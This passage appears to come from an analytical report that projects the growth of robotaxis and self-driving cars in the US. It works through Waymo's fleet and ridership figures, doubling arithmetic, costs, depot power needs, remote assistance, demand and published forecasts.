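| Teach officers to stay visible when they direct a robotaxi by hand, and to warn companies of a traffic break if there is time | A car lost sight of an officer and was in a collision; another tried to pass the police on I-280 |
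| Train police and fire crews to move a car, and log when each blockage starts and ends | A Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin, and a California fine depends on proving 30 minutes |

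## Projecting growth from today's fleets

Waymo has about 4,500 cars, while Americans have about 290 million cars and light trucks on the road. Any forecast of when self-driving vehicles will be in wide use therefore depends mostly on the assumed growth rate, and a modest change in that rate can move the date by a decade.

### The fleets in December 2026

Waymo's own posts put its number of service areas at 15, although news reports in the fall gave 13, 14 or 15. It had ten after it opened Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). Nashville followed, and Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) counted 14 on September 1. Las Vegas became the fifteenth on September 14, when Chen (2026) reported the opening in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*. Herger (2026) gave 13 in *4 Million Trips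 Per Month?*, but the table below that figure lists 14. By November, Paoletto (2026) also gave 15, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

Waymo doesn't regularly publish the size of its fleet. The table below uses figures that Bloomberg collected on September 1 and Herger republished. Most of them are minimums.

| Area | Cars | Square miles served | Cars per square mile |
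|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,200 | 330 | 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 7.5 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Atlanta | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Miami | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Nashville | 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Orlando | 50 | 60 | 0.8 |
| Houston | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Dozens each | 220 in all | About 1 or less |

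The total is at least 3,800 cars, and more than two-thirds of them are in three areas. The number of cities is therefore a poor measure of growth. Waymo expanded from five areas to 15 in 2026, but the new areas had only about a fifth of the cars in September.

Since then, Waymo has reported 24 square miles of service in Las Vegas and nearly 250 more across five older service areas. That brings the total to about 1,860 square miles, less than 2% of the country's urban land.

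Safety filings showed a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles in May, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. At half a million trips a week, a fleet of 4,000 averages about 18 rides per car per day.

Herger assumed that Waymo's cars are as busy everywhere as in the Bay Area, and estimated that they made about 4 million trips a month in total. Waymo's own figure of half a million trips a week comes to only 2.2 million a month.

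Other operators publish less. The Chinese figures below are about a year old and show only the scale.

| Operator | Vehicles | Where | Trips a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 in November 2026 | 15 US areas | More than 500,000 |
| Tesla | About 1,000 Cybercabs, by NHTSA's estimate, plus other models | Eight cities in Texas and Florida with no monitor aboard | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | Paid rides in Las Vegas; a pilot in San Francisco | Not published |
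| Baidu's Apollo Go | More than 1,000 | Mainly China | 250,000 driverless in October 2025 |
| Pony.ai | 1,159 at the end of 2025 | Mainly China's largest cities | Not published |

Tesla has added cities quickly. In March 2026 its service was still limited to Austin, according to Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

Some launches add no driverless cars. Motional opened its Las Vegas rides to every Uber customer in March, but *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026) calls this a "supervised service phase". The Chinese company WeRide and Uber will also begin in Madrid with safety operators aboard, according to The Next Web's *WeRide and Uber take their robotaxi partnership to Madrid*.

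Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025, though an observer soon returned to the cab at the truck maker's request. The company aimed to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The United States has about 3 million tractor-trailers, so even 500 would be one in 6,000.

### Has Waymo's growth slowed?

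| Date | Waymo's paid trips a week | Time to double, at the pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | – |
| November 2024 | 150,000 | 4 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 7 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | "More than half a million", on surface streets | Unknown |

The November 2024 figure comes from ABC News, the April 2025 and March 2026 figures from Levin, and the latest from Popa. Waymo's co-chief executive set a target of 1 million trips a week by the end of 2026. To meet it, the company would have to almost double its trips within weeks without offering freeway rides.

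"More than half a million" is only a minimum, so ridership may have grown in the eight months between the two most recent figures. California's data are more precise. Hubbard calculates that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, up 8% from the previous peak of 330,400 in April. If California's rides in March were near that April peak, other states had about 170,000 a week. Even with no growth outside California, the September total would then have been about 527,000.

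California's rides were also up 50% on September 2025. At that pace, they would double about every 20 months.

Ridership in California fell to an average of about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, and the quarter's total was 3% below the previous quarter's. The first pause in freeway service is a likely cause, since rides recovered after that service began to return at the end of July.

But Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California that quarter while carrying fewer passengers. The share of miles with no rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new territory, or that the freeway pause may have left its cars badly distributed. If the fleet did outgrow demand, adding cars won't increase trips proportionally. The figures for the last quarter of 2026 won't show which explanation is right,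 because they will include another freeway pause.

### How many doublings to 1% of miles

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 in its five main areas. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year:

50 million × 4 = 200 million miles a year

200 million ÷ 3.2 trillion ≈ 0.006%

Driverless miles would have to multiply by 160 to reach 1% of all miles, which takes 7.3 doublings. Reaching 10% takes 10.6 doublings, and reaching half takes 13. The dates below are counted from the spring of 2026.

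| Share of US miles | Doublings | Doubling every year | Growing 50% a year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3 | 2033 | 2038 | 2041 |
| 10% | 10.6 | 2037 | 2044 | 2047 |
| 50% | 13.0 | 2039 | 2048 | 2052 |

The starting figure leaves out Waymo's newer cities and every other company, but it affects the projection much less than the growth rate does. If the true figure were 25% higher, each milestone would come only about four months sooner with annual doubling.

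The definition of a mile matters more, because counting only miles with a passenger aboard would nearly halve Waymo's share at California's recent rate of empty driving. Waymo would then need almost one more doubling to reach each milestone, which would take up to two more years.

#### Why steady doubling fails

A fleet must add as many cars as it already has each time it doubles. A fleet of 4,000 would add 4,000 cars in its first doubling and about 8 million in its twelfth, which is half the number of new cars and light trucks Americans buy in a year. The thirteenth doubling would add as many as they buy in a full year.

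Growth usually slows well before it reaches such a limit. A common model, the logistic curve, multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the market still unfilled:

growth rate = starting rate × (1 − s ÷ K)

Here s is the present share and K is the highest share the service could reach. Suppose robotaxis suit only 10% of American driving and their share starts out doubling every year. Compared with unlimited doubling, they would reach 1% of all miles just two months later, 5% a year later and 9% more than three years later. They would never quite reach 10%.

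A forecaster can't find the ceiling by extending the early part of the curve, because growth toward a ceiling of 10% or 90% looks almost the same at today's 0.006%. An argument for a high ceiling has to be based on what people would pay for and what companies could supply.

### Vehicles and money

Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) summarizes that report and adds an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The reporting relies on unnamed people familiar with the plans.

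Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and its November recall covered 4,488, an increase of roughly 120 a month. To have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, it would have to add about 1,150 a month, nearly ten times as many.

New models could allow a large increase. Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Hyundai has said it will make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo. In July, however, Waymo was only beginning to test the Ioniq 5's automated driving, with a specialist aboard.

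Waymo's other new vehicle, the Ojai, is already in service. The fleet had about 300 of them in August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). In October, Waymo was increasing production of a new version at its plant in Mesa, Arizona. The Chinese-owned carmaker Zeekr supplies the base vehicle, so tariffs or federal limits on Chinese vehicles could interrupt supply.

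Money is a smaller obstacle for now. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October. The company doesn't publish its costs, but assuming a finished robotaxi costs $100,000, 16,000 of them would cost $1.6 billion, about a third of the loan.

Reaching 1% of American miles would be much more expensive. A Waymo car drives about 50,000 miles a year, so a fleet would need

32 billion ÷ 50,000 = 640,000 cars

At $100,000 each, 640,000 cars would cost $64 billion. If each car lasts 300,000 miles, or six years, the operators would have to buy more than 100,000 a year to keep the fleet the same size. Investors might pay for 20,000 cars in the hope of later profit, but a fleet of 640,000 would probably have to earn enough to pay for its own replacements.

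### Depots, charging and staff

Robotaxis need places to charge and staff to clean and repair them. Waymo, which has not yet opened in London, plans several service centers there with facilities managers and maintenance technicians.

A car that drives 137 miles a day and gets 2.5 miles from a kilowatt-hour needs about 55 kilowatt-hours a day. A depot for 200 cars that does all its charging in six quiet hours overnight would draw

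200 × 55 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,800 kilowatts

A charging depot for 200 cars draws roughly as much power as 1,500 homes use on average. A utility may have to install new equipment before it can supply that much at one site, which can take a year or more. Adding 16,000 cars would require 80 such depots. A company can buy cars faster than it can get depots connected, so its utility applications and depot leases are an early sign of how fast it can grow in a city.

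Cleaning is easier to expand. If one worker can clean, inspect and plug in four cars an hour, and each car comes in once a day, 20,000 cars need 5,000 hours of work a day, or 625 eight-hour shifts.

California's data show how often Waymo's remote team helped a stopped car, which is a partial measure of the remote assistance workload. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops from July to September, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The count may miss requests that agents answer while the car keeps moving.

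At that rate, 4,000 cars would need help at a stop almost twice a minute, so each of the 70 or so agents on duty would get a case about every 38 minutes. With 20,000 cars, the interval would fall to less than eight minutes. That looks manageable on an ordinary day with few new agents, but the power cut in San Francisco showed that the constraint is demand in the busiest hour.

A fleet of 640,000, by contrast, would need about 15,000 agents on duty at once at today's ratio of one agent to 43 cars, and some 60,000 employees to cover every hour of the week. To avoid hiring that many, companies would have to reduce how often cars need help. That rate did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026, and cars driving empty add to the agents' work without earning a fare.

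### Time to open a city

Waymo has become faster at opening cities.

| Area | Driverless driving begins | First public riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Late 2025 | February 2026 | August 4 |
| Houston | Late 2025 | February 2026 | August 20 |
| San Antonio | Late 2025 | February 2026 | October 14 |
| San Diego and Tampa | Summer 2026 | September 1 | October 14 |
| Denver | Summer 2026 | September 1 | Not announced by late October |
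| Las Vegas | July 2026 | September 14 | Not announced by late October |

The 2025 dates come from Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), and most of the others come from the company's later posts. Waymo took more than five months after its first public rides in Dallas to open the service to everyone, compared with six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. The company has also kept to its schedule in some cities. In November 2025 it promised rides in Las Vegas "beginning next summer", and they began about a week before that summer ended.

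The next cities may take longer to open. Waymo lists 30 American areas that it serves or plans to serve. Of the 15 it has not opened, only five are in states whose rules clearly allow a robotaxi service: Sacramento, Detroit, Charlotte, Pittsburgh and Philadelphia. Seattle, Baltimore, Boston, New York and Washington, D.C., are in places that allow only testing. Portland, Minneapolis, St. Louis and Chicago are in states with no specific law, and New Orleans is in Louisiana, whose law covers only commercial vehicles. Several of the 15 also have long, snowy winters.

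Waymo could grow for years by adding cars where it already operates. It would have about 14,000 cars across the 1,860 square miles it serves if every area had as many per square mile as Los Angeles had in September. A plan for 20,000 cars therefore depends more on finding enough passengers in its current cities than on expanding to new ones.

### Demand

Taking over all of today's ride-hailing would bring robotaxis only to about 1% of American miles. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, put their share of US ride-hailing trips at 0.27% in late 2024, when Waymo was providing about 150,000 trips a week. That implies about 55 million ride-hailing trips a week in all. If each covers 4.25 miles, the recent average for Waymo in California, and robotaxis drive empty as much as Waymo's do there:

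55 million × 52 × 4.25 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 23 billion miles a year

That is 0.7% of all driving. Longer trips would raise the figure and less empty driving would lower it, but neither would change the conclusion. To reach 10% of miles, robotaxis would have to replace many trips that people now make in their own cars.

Price is the main difficulty. A $20 robotaxi fare for a 4.25-mile trip is about $4.70 a mile. Owning and running a new car costs around 80 cents a mile, and an extra trip costs someone who already owns the car much less per mile. Robotaxis would have to become several times cheaper to compete for the daily commute, though they can already compete where parking is expensive or the passenger can't drive.

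Waymo says 36% of its San Francisco riders feel that the service has helped them rely less on a personal car. This is some evidence that people will change their habits, but it comes from people who already chose robotaxis in one of the country's densest cities, and relying less on a car is a smaller step than selling it. A more useful survey would compare how many households gave up a car near a robotaxi service and in similar areas without one.

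### How fast could private cars change over?

Most American miles are in privately owned vehicles, so a forecast of half of all miles probably depends on self-driving cars that households can buy. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have about 290 million on the road:

290 million ÷ 16 million ≈ 18 years

If every new vehicle sold from January 2027 were self-driving, and every buyer replaced the oldest car still on the road, half the fleet would be self-driving by early 2036 and all of it by 2045. This is the shortest possible replacement time at current sales. But sales of self-driving vehicles have not begun, and people scrap some newer cars after crashes while keeping some old ones for decades.

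A gradual start takes longer. Suppose the self-driving share of new sales rises evenly from zero to 100% over 20 years. After t years, the number sold would be

16 million × t² ÷ 40

Cumulative sales of self-driving cars would reach 145 million, half the fleet, after 19 years. If sales began in 2030, that would be 2049, assuming none of the cars had been scrapped. If sales began in 2035 and self-driving cars took 30 years to reach 100% of new-car sales, it would be 2058. They would account for half of all miles driven somewhat sooner than they made up half the fleet.

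A software update could avoid this wait. Tesla has long said that cars it has already sold will one day drive themselves without supervision. An update that made 3 million of them self-driving would convert about 1% of the American fleet at once. Tesla would first have to show that the older cars' cameras and computers are good enough. Forecasts based on sales figures should give this possibility its own probability.

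### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The table compares six recent targets and forecasts with the arithmetic above. They measure different things, so their dates can't be ranked from early to late.

| Who and when | Milestone | Interest | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's co-chief executive, March 2026 | 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | Runs the company | Almost doubling within weeks |
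| Waymo's plan, reported in October 2026 | 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 | Needs lenders and suppliers to expect growth | About 1,150 more vehicles a month |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | 35,000 US robotaxis and about 8% of the ride-hailing market in 2030 | Sells research and banking services to investors and companies | A fleet that doubles about every 17 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2025 | 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 (median answer) | Nonprofit; some panelists work in the AI industry | Trips that double about every 11 months |
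| World Economic Forum with Boston Consulting Group, 2025 | Level 4 cars are about 4% of new personal cars sold worldwide in 2035 | Business members and consulting clients include carmakers | Private sales that start within a few years |
| Litman, April 2026 | Half of the US fleet by 2060 | Independent transport planner, long critical of optimistic forecasts | Private sales that start by about the mid-2030s |

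Goldman Sachs's figures are consistent with each other. At 18 rides a day, 35,000 cars would provide about 4.4 million trips a week, or 8% of 55 million weekly trips. The required growth is close to what Waymo achieved in 2026, when its fleet grew from about 3,000 early in the year to 4,488 in November. If Waymo carried out its plan, it would have more than half of the fleet the bank projects for 2030 three years early.

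The expert panel was more optimistic. Its forecast of 20% would mean about 11 million trips a week, which would take about 88,000 cars at today's 18 rides per car per day. Waymo doubled its trips in the 11 months to March 2026, but it would have to keep up that pace for another four years to reach 11 million on its own, and rides in California have grown more slowly over the past year. The forecast is easier to believe if Tesla, or another company with its own factories, also succeeds.

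Even the 88,000 cars in the panel's forecast would account for only 0.14% of the miles driven in America, assuming each drove 50,000 miles a year. Robotaxis could still take most of an Uber driver's work in Phoenix before a highway planner in Ohio has any reason to change a traffic model.

The two long-range forecasts depend on self-driving cars being sold to ordinary households, which has not happened yet. The World Economic Forum's 4% of sales would be a much smaller share of cars in use, so it is compatible with Litman's forecast of half by 2060. If no such car is on sale by the mid-2030s, Litman's date will be too early unless robotaxis have by then replaced a large part of private driving.
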